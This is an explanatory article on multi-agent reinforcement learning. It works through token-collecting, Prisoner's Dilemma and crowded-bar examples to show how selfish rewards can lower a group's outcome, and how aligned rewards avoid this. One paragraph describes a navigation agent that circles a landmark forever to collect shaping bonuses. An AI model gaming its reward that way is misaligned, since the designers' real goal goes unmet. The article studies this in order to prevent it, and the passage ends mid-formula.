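# Why selfish individual rewards can make learning agents perform worse as they improve

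## Individual reward, collective outcome and learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent chooses actions and receives a number in return, its reward, and training changes the agent so that it earns more. The designer usually also wants a high score for the group as a whole. Agents may get steadily better at earning their own rewards while the group's score falls, even when the learning algorithm has no bug and no agent aims at harm. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, linked this effect to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture and the pasture deteriorates. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports a simulation of bar customers in which the group's score fell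 over time.

### Agents, rewards and G

The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), starts from a simple loop. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then the environment changes and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards over one run, or episode, often with later rewards given less weight. The agent learns by trial and error, as the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought reward. The agent does not need to represent why an action was rewarded or who else was harmed by it.

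The simplest way to train a group is to run this loop separately for each member, which makes the members independent learners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines these as agents that each run a single-agent algorithm on their own observations and rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. This approach takes little computation because each agent chooses only among its own actions. A central controller for ten agents with five actions each would have to choose among $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues note that independent learners often perform about as well as much more elaborate methods.

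But the assumption behind it is false, because the other agents in the environment are learning too. When one agent updates its policy, the best reply to that policy changes, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays the same. So a drop in an agent's reward is not by itself a sign that the agent has got worse at anything.

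An agent's individual reward is the number it is trained to increase. The reward is selfish when it counts only that agent's own gain. The collective outcome, G, is the number the designer uses to judge the whole group. Wolpert and Tumer call it "world utility" and stress that it comes from outside the system. For a national economy, G could be average gross domestic product, even though the people in it mostly pursue their own goals. A common choice for G is the sum of the agents' returns, which Albrecht and colleagues call social welfare.

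When G is the sum of the agents' rewards, it can fall only if at least one agent's reward falls. This needs explaining, because every agent is learning to raise its own reward.

### Two agents and two tokens

Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, give an example small enough to work through completely. Six squares lie in a row. Agent 1 starts on square 1 and agent 2 on square 4. A token worth 10 lies on square 3 and one worth 5 on square 6. Each agent makes two moves, each left or right. An agent collects a token by stepping onto its square, which removes the token. An agent's selfish reward is the total value of the tokens it collects. G is the total value of the tokens the two agents collect.

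Agent 1 can reach only the larger token, and only by moving right twice. Suppose it does so. Everything then depends on agent 2:

| Agent 2's plan | Agent 1 collects | Agent 2 collects | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Left first, then either way | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right, then left | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best joint plan sends both agents to the right and collects 15, but it does not last under selfish rewards. If agent 2 steps left instead, it reaches the larger token one move before agent 1 and raises its own reward from 5 to 10. Agent 1's reward drops from 10 to 0, so G falls from 15 to 10.

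That loss of 10 is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on the rewards of the others. Agent 2's learning algorithm receives the gain of 5 but not the loss, so it moves agent 2 to the left even though the sum of the rewards falls. Agent 1's algorithm receives the loss, but agent 1 has no action that would undo it.

The resulting state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. Albrecht and colleagues describe how to check for one by taking each agent in turn, holding the others fixed, and looking for a better reply. Agent 2 has no better reply because 10 is the most it can collect, and agent 1 has none because it gets nothing whatever it does. The plan worth 15 fails this check because agent 2 has a better reply. Stepping left is agent 2's best plan whatever agent 1 does, so every equilibrium under selfish rewards has a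 G of 10. Tumer and colleagues conclude that learning agents that stumble on the better plan will not keep following it.

### Competence rises, G falls

The claim is that competence rises during training while G falls. Competence means how well an agent does on its individual reward given what the others are doing. The qualification is needed because raw reward depends on both the agent's own skill and the others' behaviour.

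Tumer and colleagues separate them with a measure they call "intelligence": the share of an agent's possible moves that would have done no better than the one it made, with all other agents' moves held fixed. A score of 1 means that the agent could not have done better by changing only its own move. When every agent scores 1, the group is in a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-token example, each agent has four possible plans (two moves, each left or right). When both agents go right, agent 2 scores 0.5, because the two plans that begin with a step left would have given it more reward. After it switches to stepping left first, it scores 1. Agent 1 scores 1 both before and after the switch, even though its reward falls from 10 to 0, because no other plan would then have given it any reward. The switch therefore doubles agent 2's competence and leaves agent 1's unchanged, while G falls by a third.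 Scoring agent 2's plans by G instead of by its selfish reward reverses the order, so that going right scores 1 and stepping left scores 0.75.

The discussion so far concerns the same agents before and after learning. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues for a related claim, that populations of more sophisticated agents sometimes do worse than populations of simpler ones. This comparison is between different agents, so the claim could be true even if training never lowered G for any of them.

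### A falling outcome and an inefficient one

The example so far has a weakness as evidence for the claim, because the fall from 15 to 10 starts from the best possible plan, whereas training normally starts from near-random behaviour.

Tumer and colleagues give no random baseline for the two tokens, but it can be calculated if each agent moves left or right with equal probability and a left move from square 1 leaves agent 1 in place. Agent 2 moves left first in half of episodes and collects 10, and it moves right twice in a quarter of them and collects 5, for an average of 6.25. Agent 1 moves right twice in a quarter of episodes and finds the token worth 10 still there in half of those, for an average of 1.25. G therefore averages 7.5.

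Selfish learning from this start raises G from 7.5 to 10. The final state is inefficient, 5 short of the best, but better than the start. Researchers measure the shortfall with the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible outcome to the outcome at the worst equilibrium (here 15 to 10, or 1.5). This ratio does not depend on where learning began, so a bad equilibrium does not by itself show that learning made the outcome worse.

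G can also rise and then fall during training. Suppose agent 1 learns first and always goes right while agent 2 still moves at random. Agent 1 now averages 5, agent 2 still averages 6.25, and G has risen to 11.25. Then agent 2 learns to step left, and G drops to 10. G is still higher than it was at the start of training, but it fell in the second half because agent 2 became more competent. Any claim that learning lowered G therefore needs to include the point from which the change is measured.

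In some games, G falls even when agents start by acting at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, each receives −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect; if only one defects, it receives 0 and the other −5. Agents that choose at random average −2.25 each, so G is −4.5. Defecting is always the better reply, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and agents that learn to reach it lower G to −6.

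Real learners may not reach this equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues report a theoretical analysis of idealised independent learners, which found that in games of this kind they may never settle, and that their rewards can then average above the equilibrium level. The equilibrium shows the direction of selfish improvement, but it takes an experiment to show that a given algorithm gets there. The same paper by Tumer and colleagues includes such an experiment, in which selfish learners on a larger grid with ten agents ended up collecting less than agents that moved at random.

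### Why one curve is not enough

Researchers usually report a training run with a learning curve, which plots return against training time. Supporting the claim here requires at least two curves, one for individual reward and one for G. Only the G curve shows the harm to the group, but without the reward curve, a fall in G could just as well mean that the agents failed to learn.

Individual rewards can fall along with G, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both agents cooperate, each receives −1. If one switches to defection, its reward rises to 0 and the other's drops to −5. The other can then raise its own reward from −5 to −3 by defecting too. Each switch benefits the agent that makes it, given what its partner is doing at the time, but both agents end at −3, worse than where they began, and G falls from −2 to −5 to −6.

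An agent's reward can fall or stay flat even as the agent becomes more competent. Albrecht and colleagues show reward curves for two agents in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Readers cannot tell from the curves whether either agent learned anything, although each would by then beat an untrained opponent. Albrecht and colleagues suggest testing the learning agents against a fixed opponent.

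Regret, another check, is the difference between what an agent earned over a series of episodes and what the best single action would have earned against the moves the others actually made. In a ten-episode Prisoner's Dilemma in the textbook, one agent earns −21 where constant defection would have earned −15, a regret of 6, or 0.6 per episode. Both agents have zero regret in this game only if they always defect, which produces the lowest combined reward. A researcher who tracked only regret would therefore see that outcome as an improvement.

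*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) includes a plot in which both agents' rewards rise over training while their rate of collective success falls. Both rewards can rise because collective success is not measured as their sum. The researchers produced this result deliberately by reversing the sign of a term in the learning rule that normally helps the agents cooperate. The plot is a good illustration of the pattern to look for, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary selfish learners behave this way.

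### Flawed rewards without other agents

A single agent's reward can also rise while the outcome gets worse. Designers often use a shaped reward, which adds extra rewards to guide learning towards a distant goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a navigation agent that earns a bonus for reaching landmarks along its route. The agent may learn to circle one landmark forever, collecting bonuses, instead of going on to its destination.

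Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses of the wrong mathematical form, and worked out a form that is safe. The designer assigns every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how good it is to be there, and pays the agent for the change in potential with each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

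where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, and all that remains is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential of every final state is zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) spells out for episodes of finite length, the total is just $-\Phi(s_0)$. It depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did, so going round in circles earns nothing extra. Some authors, among them those of *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), reserve the word "shaping" for bonuses of this form.

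The circling navigation agent and the token collectors would look alike on a plot of reward against G, but they can be told apart by removing the other agents. The navigation agent still circles. Without agent 1, though, agent 2's selfish reward is identical to G. The problem arises when agent 1 is present, because agent 2's reward leaves out agent 1's loss.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the safe form of shaping to several agents and proves that it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These bonuses might help the two token collectors learn faster, but agent 2 would still have an incentive to step left, so this problem needs a different remedy.

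## The crowded bar, worked through

In the two-token example, one agent gained at the expense of one other agent. In a crowd, each newcomer takes a little from everybody already there, and the total loss grows with the crowd. In 1999 Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, simulated this with a variant of the El Farol bar problem, which *AI-Farol* (2026) describes as a well-known model of agents repeatedly deciding whether to visit a crowded venue. Their paper *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes the experiment, as does *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Europhysics Letters, 2000).

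### Seven nights and 168 agents

Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to the bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth

$$V(x) = a\,x\,e^{-x/6}$$

where $a$ sets how much that night matters. G for the week is the sum of the seven values. The value of a night rises until it has six visitors and falls from then on. With 24 visitors, a night is worth only a fifth of what it is worth with six.

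Each agent receives an equal-share reward, which divides the value of a night by the number of visitors:

$$r(x) = \frac{V(x)}{x} = a\,e^{-x/6}$$

Wolpert and colleagues call this "uniform division" and describe it as the natural, "naive" choice. Each night's shares add up to that night's value, so the 168 individual rewards add up to G. Each extra visitor cuts everyone's share by about 15%, because it multiplies the share by $e^{-1/6}$, or about 0.846.

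The researchers explain the low value of a nearly empty night by saying that the bar lacks activity. That explanation doesn't really match the equal-share reward, under which a lone visitor gets the largest share and no one ever gains from company. A nearly empty night lowers G only because few agents are there to collect a reward.

The experiment had two versions. In one, a single night had $a = 7$ and the other six had $a = 0$, so only one night was worth anything. In the other, all seven nights had $a = 1$.

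### How the agents learn

Each agent keeps seven numbers, its estimates of the reward for each night. At the end of the week it moves the estimate for the night it attended part of the way towards the reward it just received:

$$\hat r_k \leftarrow \hat r_k + \eta\,(r - \hat r_k)$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the estimate for night $k$, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The other six estimates stay the same, even if attendance on those nights has changed.

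The agent then picks its next night at random, with better odds for nights with higher estimates:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\hat r_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{\hat r_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly an agent's estimates affect its choice of night. Suppose an agent's estimate is 0.10 for one night and 0 for the other six. At a temperature of 1, it picks the better night 16% of the time, slightly more often than the one time in seven expected from random choice. At 0.1 it picks that night 31% of the time, and at 0.01 almost always. The researchers lowered the temperature over time, so that the agents tried all the nights early on and relied increasingly on their estimates later.

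These agents are the simplest kind of independent learner, and they don't forecast attendance. Wolpert and Tumer call the algorithm "extremely primitive" and say they chose it for its teaching value.

### The result

The researchers ran each version 50 times and averaged G week by week. Under the equal-share reward, G was very poor and got worse as the agents learned, both with one valuable night and with seven equally valuable ones.

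The same agents with the same settings reached the best possible G when the researchers gave them other rewards. So the learning algorithm was good enough to find the solution, and the equal-share reward caused the poor result.

Wolpert and colleagues explain the version with one valuable night as a tragedy of the commons. Every agent does best by attending the same night, but when they all do, they shrink the total they have to share. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* applies the same label to the version with seven equal nights and illustrates it with a typical week's attendance. But the explanation fits this version less well, because selfish agents spread out across equal nights instead of crowding together. The formula for $V(x)$ is simple enough that we can work out by hand what goes wrong in each version. The calculations below are not the researchers'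 own.

### One valuable night

Only attendance on the valuable night matters here:

| Visitors | Each visitor receives | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 15.45 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 15.26 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 11.37 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 3.08 |
| 48 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 168 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

G is highest, at 15.45, when six agents attend the valuable night and the other 162 are scattered over nights that are worth nothing. If a seventh agent switches to the valuable night, its reward rises from 0 to 2.18. The six who were already there drop from 2.58 to 2.18 each, a loss of 0.395 per agent and 2.37 in total, so G falls by 0.19. The newcomer's reward leaves out the others' loss, as it did with the two tokens.

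The same comparison works for a crowd of any size. If $n$ visitors are already there, a newcomer receives $a\,e^{-(n+1)/6}$, and each of the others loses

$$a\,e^{-n/6} - a\,e^{-(n+1)/6} = \left(e^{1/6} - 1\right) a\,e^{-(n+1)/6}$$

The factor $e^{1/6} - 1$ is about 0.18, so each visitor already present loses 18% of what the newcomer gains. With five visitors present, the total loss is 91% of the gain, so G still rises. With six it is 109%, and with 24 it is 435%, so G falls. The newcomer still gains in every case, because its share is always positive and the other nights give it no reward.

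So going to the valuable night is the best choice whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium has all 168 agents there. G is then $7 \times 168 \times e^{-28}$, which is less than a billionth.

At a high temperature the agents choose almost at random, so random choice is the natural baseline for G. An agent on the valuable night starts from a share of $7e^{-1/6}$. Each of the other 167 agents turns up with probability 1/7 and, if it does, multiplies that share by $e^{-1/6}$. The average share is

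$$7\,e^{-1/6}\left(\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{7}e^{-1/6}\right)^{167} \approx 0.146$$

and an average of 24 visitors makes an expected G of about 3.50. (This is a little more than the 3.08 that exactly 24 visitors produce, because a quiet week adds more to G than an equally busy one removes.)

Under selfish learning, G falls from its random starting level of 3.50 towards zero, whereas in the two-token example it did not end below its starting level. An average of 24 visitors a night is already well above six, and each agent that learns which night gives a high reward makes the crowding worse.

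The agents do become more competent. In an average week of random choices, 144 of them attend a worthless night and would have earned more on the valuable one. At the equilibrium, none of them could earn more by switching.

### Why the crowd grows slowly

Agents that follow this learning rule won't all choose the valuable night at once. As the crowd grows, the reward for joining it shrinks quickly, and the agents' estimates for the seven nights become nearly equal. Small differences between estimates have little influence on choices unless the temperature is very low.

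The level at which the crowd settles can be calculated for any fixed temperature, if every agent's estimates are assumed to match the true average rewards:

| Temperature | Agents on the valuable night | Share of agents making their best choice | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 24 | 14% | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 19% | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 26% | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 55 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Zero | 168 | 100% | almost 0 |

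The table is idealised, since the real agents' estimates lag behind changes in attendance, but its temperatures are plausible. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up with 60 agents and other rewards, Wolpert and Tumer got their best results at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.2, depending on the reward.

In this bar, cooling moves more agents to the night that is best for each of them and reduces what they all receive, even though it is meant to help a learner use what it has learned. At a temperature of 0.01, only a quarter of the agents make their best choice, but G has already lost over 90% of its starting value.

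The main cause is the equal-share reward, not a lack of coordination. If each agent went to the valuable night with a probability of 3.9%, without any communication, about 6.5 of them would turn up in an average week and G would average 14.2, not far below the best possible 15.45. Agents with an equal-share reward won't stay at 3.9%, because each would earn more by going every week.

### Seven equal nights

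When all nights have $a = 1$, the share is $e^{-x/6}$ on every night, so an agent gets the most on the emptiest night. Agents move from fuller nights to emptier ones until none can gain by moving. Since 168 divides evenly by seven, this happens only when every night has exactly 24 visitors. In any other arrangement, two nights differ by at least two visitors, and an agent on the fuller one can gain by moving to the other.

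This sounds like a sensible way to use a bar. But 24 visitors a night make G

$$7 \times 24 \times e^{-4} \approx 3.08$$

while random choice again gives an expected 3.50. (It matches the earlier figure because seven nights with $a = 1$ contribute as much on average as one night with $a = 7$.) The perfectly even spread is 12% worse than choosing at random.

For example, two nights with 30 and 18 visitors are worth 0.20 and 0.90, or 1.10 together. If six agents move from the busier night to the quieter one, both nights have 24 visitors and are worth 0.44 each, or 0.88 together, which is a fifth less than before.

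The first of those moves shows who pays for it:

| Who | Change in total reward |
|---|---|
| The agent that moves | +0.035 |
| The 29 agents it leaves behind | +0.035 |
| The 18 agents it joins | −0.138 |
| G | −0.067 |

The agents left behind benefit only slightly, because their night was so full that one departure hardly improves it. The 18 agents on the quieter night lose more from the switch.

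In mathematical terms, the value of a night is convex above 12 visitors, meaning that its curve bends upwards. The second derivative is

$$V''(x) = \frac{x - 12}{36}\,e^{-x/6}$$

which is negative below 12 and positive above it. The value is falling on both sides of 12, but above 12 the fall slows down as the night fills. Adding a visitor to a packed night therefore does less damage than adding one to a merely busy night. With an average of 24 per night, nearly all nights are in this range, and G is higher when the crowd is lopsided.

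The even spread is a local minimum of G. Any agent that switches nights on its own raises G but lowers its own reward, so a selfish learner has no reason to switch. For example, if one agent moves from a night with 24 agents to another with 24, leaving 23 and 25, G rises by about 0.006, while that agent's reward falls from 0.018 to 0.016.

G is highest when six agents attend on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all go on the seventh. Each six-person night contributes 2.21, for a total of 13.24, and the packed night adds almost nothing.

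The published numbers fit this picture. For a typical example at week 2000, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports that selfish learners had spread out evenly and gives an average G of 3.25. Agents given a reward designed to avoid the problem had found the lopsided arrangement, and their average G was 13.05.

The G of 3.25 lies between the values for random choice and a perfectly even spread. Under random choice, nightly attendance has a standard deviation of about 4.5 visitors. A G of 3.25 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the learners had removed much of the accidental unevenness but not all of it.

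The fall from 3.50 to 3.25 is only 7%, and the comparison is rough because 3.50 is a calculated baseline while 3.25 is reported for a single example. The researchers' description of the curves averaged over 50 runs is stronger evidence that G fell. The best possible G is 13.24, almost 10 higher than 3.25, but nearly all of that gap already exists when the agents choose at random. In this version, selfish learning mostly fails to repair a bad situation and makes it slightly worse. The version with one valuable night is much better evidence that learning itself can destroy most of the value.

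### How much depends on the crowd

The population is four times what the bar can hold, since seven nights with six visitors each would take 42 agents. Wolpert and Tumer explain that they chose this number to rule out trivial solutions and to make sure that the agents had to "cooperate" to maximise G. With equal nights, the choice determines whether selfish learning does any harm at all:

| Agents | Average per night | G, random choice | G, even spread | Best possible G |
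|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6 | 14.32 | 15.45 | 15.45 |
| 84 | 12 | 11.29 | 11.37 | 13.26 |
| 168 | 24 | 3.50 | 3.08 | 13.24 |

With 42 selfish agents, spreading out evenly produces the best possible outcome, because the emptiest night is also the one where a visitor adds most to G. With 84, it still does slightly better than random but falls well short of the best. Spreading out evenly lowers G only when the bar is more crowded than that. The agents, their rewards and their learning rule are the same in all three rows.

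The version with one valuable night is less sensitive to population size. When 42 agents choose nights at random, on average six pick the valuable night and G is 14.32. If all 42 learn to go that night, G drops to 0.27. Selfish learning lowers G here because the agents have no other night worth moving to.

### What is artificial about the bar

Every agent has to pick a night. Staying at home appears only in the calculation of one of the other rewards, which compares G with what it would be if an agent had attended no night. If agents could stay at home, 42 of them could give all seven nights their ideal attendance while the rest stayed away, and G would reach 15.45 instead of 13.24.

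Selfish agents would not stay at home if doing so earned them nothing. Each agent's share, $e^{-x/6}$, is always positive, so even the most crowded night at the bar gives a higher reward than staying at home. In the version with one valuable night, choosing one of the six worthless nights is already equivalent to staying at home, and the learners stop choosing them.

The collapse to almost zero depends on this detail. Suppose an agent could earn 1 by doing something else. In the version with one valuable night, the eleventh visitor would still receive 1.12, but a twelfth would get only 0.95 and would stay away. The night would still be overcrowded, but it would be worth 12.31, four-fifths of its best value. How far selfish learning can lower G therefore depends partly on the agents' alternatives.

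The best outcome with equal nights is also an odd one to aim for, because it gives 36 agents a reward of 0.37 each and leaves 132 with practically nothing. Under the even spread everybody gets 0.018, so 132 of the 168 agents are better off there, even though G is far lower. A designer who controls machines may not care how the reward is distributed, but one who represents 168 customers probably would. Taking turns on the packed night would remove most of this objection, since each agent would then average 0.079 a week, over four times its reward under the even spread. But the equal-share reward gives nobody a reason to take a turn there.

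Later researchers kept this feature. In a benchmark known as the beach problem, 100 simulated tourists choose among six sections of a beach, each with the same value curve as a night at the bar. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) gives the best possible outcome as 11.04, with 70 tourists on one section and six on each of the others. It reports that a selfish "local" reward did worse than rewards designed for the problem. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) repeats the experiment and also reports that the local reward was among the worst performers.

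These results are weaker support for the bar experiment than they might seem. The local reward gives each tourist the whole value of its section, $x\,e^{-x/6}$, rather than an equal share, so the individual rewards no longer add up to G. On an overfull section, a tourist gains under either reward by moving to a quieter one, but on a nearly empty section the local reward rises as more tourists join. Malialis and colleagues also start every episode with the tourists spread evenly along the beach, which gives a G of about 6.22 by the same formula. That is already close to where selfish agents would end up. A poor result from that start is evidence that selfish rewards are inefficient in a crowd, but it can't show that learning made the crowd do worse.

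Rădulescu and colleagues raise a different objection to such benchmarks, which also applies to the bar. The sections of the beach are independent of one another, as are the nights at the bar, where a crowd on Friday does not affect the value of Saturday. In a road network or an electricity grid, by contrast, using one part changes the load on others.

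## When a gain in individual reward lowers the collective outcome

In both the two-token game and the crowded bar, an agent raised its own reward through an action that reduced the others' rewards by more than it gained. Not every selfish gain has this effect. For agents that learn in small steps, a single equation compares the gains with the losses and shows whether G rises or falls.

### Private gains and externalities

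Suppose each agent $i$ has some adjustable numbers $w_i$, such as the probabilities of its actions, and its reward $r_i$ depends on everybody's numbers. A gradient learner moves its own numbers in the direction in which its own reward rises fastest while the others stand still:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \nabla_i r_i$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the slope with respect to $w_i$ alone. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) analyses two players who learn this way. The basic version assumes that both players have full information about the game, but players who see only each other's last move can use a noisy version.

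Let G be the sum of the rewards. G changes because every agent changes its numbers, and each agent's step affects its own reward and everyone else's. The chain rule separates the two effects:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \underbrace{\sum_i \left\|\nabla_i r_i\right\|^2}_{\text{private gains}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_i r_j \cdot \nabla_i r_i}_{\text{externalities}}$$

The private gains are squares, so they are never negative, but the externalities can have either sign. G falls exactly when the externalities are negative and larger in size than the private gains.

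Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, illustrate the gap between expected and actual gains with two firms whose profits are $w_1 w_2$ and $-w_1 w_2$. If each firm takes a step and calculates its gain assuming the other doesn't change, the expected gains add up to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The actual change in total profit is zero, because the two profits always cancel.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the externalities are larger than the gains. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. With the textbook's payoffs, listed as the original rewards in the table below, agent 1's expected reward is

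$$r_1 = pq - 2p + 3q - 3$$

The slope of agent 1's reward in $p$ is $q - 2$, which is always negative, so agent 1 learns to cooperate less. When both agents choose at random, the slope is −1.5 and agent 1's private gain is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ per unit of time. The same change in $p$ lowers agent 2's reward by $3.5 \times 1.5 = 5.25$ per unit of time. Across both agents, the private gains total 4.5 and the externalities total −10.5, so G falls at a rate of 6.

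The term $3q$ does all the damage. It depends only on what agent 2 does, so agent 1 can't influence it and it plays no part in what agent 1 learns. Suppose we replace $3q - 3$ with $-3q$ and make the matching change for agent 2:

| Outcome | Original rewards | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −4 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −5 for the other | −3 for the defector, −2 for the other |
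| Both defect | −3 each | 0 each |
| G under random choice | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| G after both learn to defect | −6 | 0 |

In both versions, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes games like these as strategically equivalent, because every player compares its options the same way in both, and notes that they have the same Nash equilibria. Gradient learners would take identical steps in the two games, and their competence would rise identically. G starts at −4.5 in both games but then falls in one and rises in the other, so a designer can't predict its direction from the agents' incentives alone.

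The equation is exact only for very small steps, and large simultaneous steps can have effects that it does not include. For small steps, the same reasoning applies to any learner whose updates would raise its own reward if the other agents stayed the same, even if it does not follow the steepest slope.

### One crowded resource

The equation becomes simpler when all the agents are deciding whether to use a single resource. Let $x$ be the number of users, let each receive $r(x)$, and let the alternative be worth nothing. Then $G = x\,r(x)$, and if we treat $x$ as continuous,

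$$\frac{dG}{dx} = r(x) + x\,r'(x)$$

The newcomer receives $r(x)$, and the users already there lose $x\,|r'(x)|$ between them. Selfish learners keep joining as long as $r(x)$ is positive. G therefore starts to fall once

$$x\,|r'(x)| > r(x)$$

The collective reward G falls when one per cent more users cuts each user's reward by more than one per cent. On the bar's valuable night, each user's reward is $r(x) = 7e^{-x/6}$, whose slope is $-r(x)/6$, so the condition becomes $x > 6$. This matches the previous section, where the seventh visitor was the first to lower G.

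Many crowded resources never meet this condition:

| Reward per user | When an extra user lowers G |
|---|---|
| $a$ (no crowding) | Never |
| $a/\sqrt{x}$ | Never |
| $a/x$ (a fixed prize, shared equally) | Never, since G stays at $a$ |
| $a(1 - x/K)$ | Above $K/2$ users |
| $a\,e^{-x/6}$ (the bar) | Above 6 users |

When the reward is $a/\sqrt{x}$, each newcomer lowers the reward of everyone already there, but their combined loss is only half of what the newcomer gains. If the reward instead falls linearly, selfish agents keep joining until the resource has $K$ users and $G$ is zero.

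If the alternative gives each agent a reward of $b$ instead of zero, a newcomer gains $r(x) - b$, and the condition becomes $x\,|r'(x)| > r(x) - b$. With $b = 1$, the best attendance on the valuable night drops from six to four. The collective outcome therefore starts to fall at a lower attendance, but the fall also ends sooner because selfish agents stop coming after the eleventh visitor.

### Aligned rewards

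A reward is aligned when it ranks an agent's options in the same order as G does. Wolpert and Tumer's word for this is "factored". Write $a_i$ and $a_i'$ for two possible actions of agent $i$, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others, and $g_i$ for the agent's reward. The reward is aligned if

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i', a_{-i})$$

for every pair of actions and every combination of the others' actions. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, use the same definition for teams whose members act in a fixed order, including teams of language models.

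G meets the definition, and so does G minus any amount that the agent's action cannot change. More generally, Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is aligned exactly when it is a function of G and of things outside the agent's control, and rises with G.

When rewards are aligned with G, a gradient learner's step can't push G down, because the slope of its reward points the same way as the slope of G with respect to that agent's numbers. Alignment also removes the conflict between scores in the two-token game, where stepping left raised agent 2's score under its selfish reward but lowered its score under G. Wolpert and Tumer show that the two scores are always equal under an aligned reward, so a better learner is also better for the group, given what the others do.

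The guarantee covers one agent's change at a time. Suppose five agents attend the valuable night and every agent's reward is G. G is 15.21, and any one of the others would raise it to 15.45 by joining. If ten of them join in the same week, attendance reaches 15 and G drops to 8.62, even though each agent would have raised G by joining alone. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* concludes that an aligned system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons. This holds at equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own reward at G's expense, but G can still dip before the agents reach equilibrium.

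Wolpert and Tumer point out that even when rewards are aligned, one agent's improvement can reduce another's reward by any amount, as long as G does not fall.

### Why a sum of rewards is not enough

Individual rewards can be misaligned with G even when G is their sum. G must then rise if every agent's reward rises, a property Wolpert and Tumer call "weak triviality". They warn that a system can have this property and still move to the lowest possible G.

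The property compares situations where one is better for every agent, but selfish learners rarely choose between such situations, because each algorithm changes one agent in response to that agent's reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both rewards, but neither agent can make that move alone, and one that cooperates while the other defects lowers its own reward.

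Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a rush-hour motorway without metering lights, the signals that limit how quickly cars may enter. Suppose each driver is rewarded for a quick journey, and G is the sum of these rewards. G would be higher if all drivers behaved as though the lights were there, but each driver could then get home sooner by ignoring the imaginary lights. Drivers who obeyed them would be better off as a group, even though they would be less competent, in the sense that each would respond less well to what the others do.

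When G is the sum of the agents' rewards, one agent's gain cannot lower G if nobody can be made worse off without agreeing to it. The same paper describes a market in which each agent's reward depends only on the goods it owns. If binding contracts guarantee the result of every trade, and agents accept only trades that benefit them, no agent's reward falls, so G doesn't fall either. The bar has no such contracts, so the six agents there on a good night cannot stop a seventh from coming.

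### Alignment depends on the state

The equal-share reward in the one-night bar is not fully aligned with G. It encourages agents to attend the valuable night, which raises G for the first six agents but lowers it for each agent after them.

Researchers measure partial alignment with the degree of factoredness, in a form due to Agogino and Tumer. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for learning agents. The measure takes pairs of situations $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in what agent $i$ does, and counts how often the agent's reward and G move in the same direction:

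$$F_i = \frac{\sum_{z}\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z) - g_i(z'))\,(G(z) - G(z'))\big]}{\sum_{z}\sum_{z'} 1}$$

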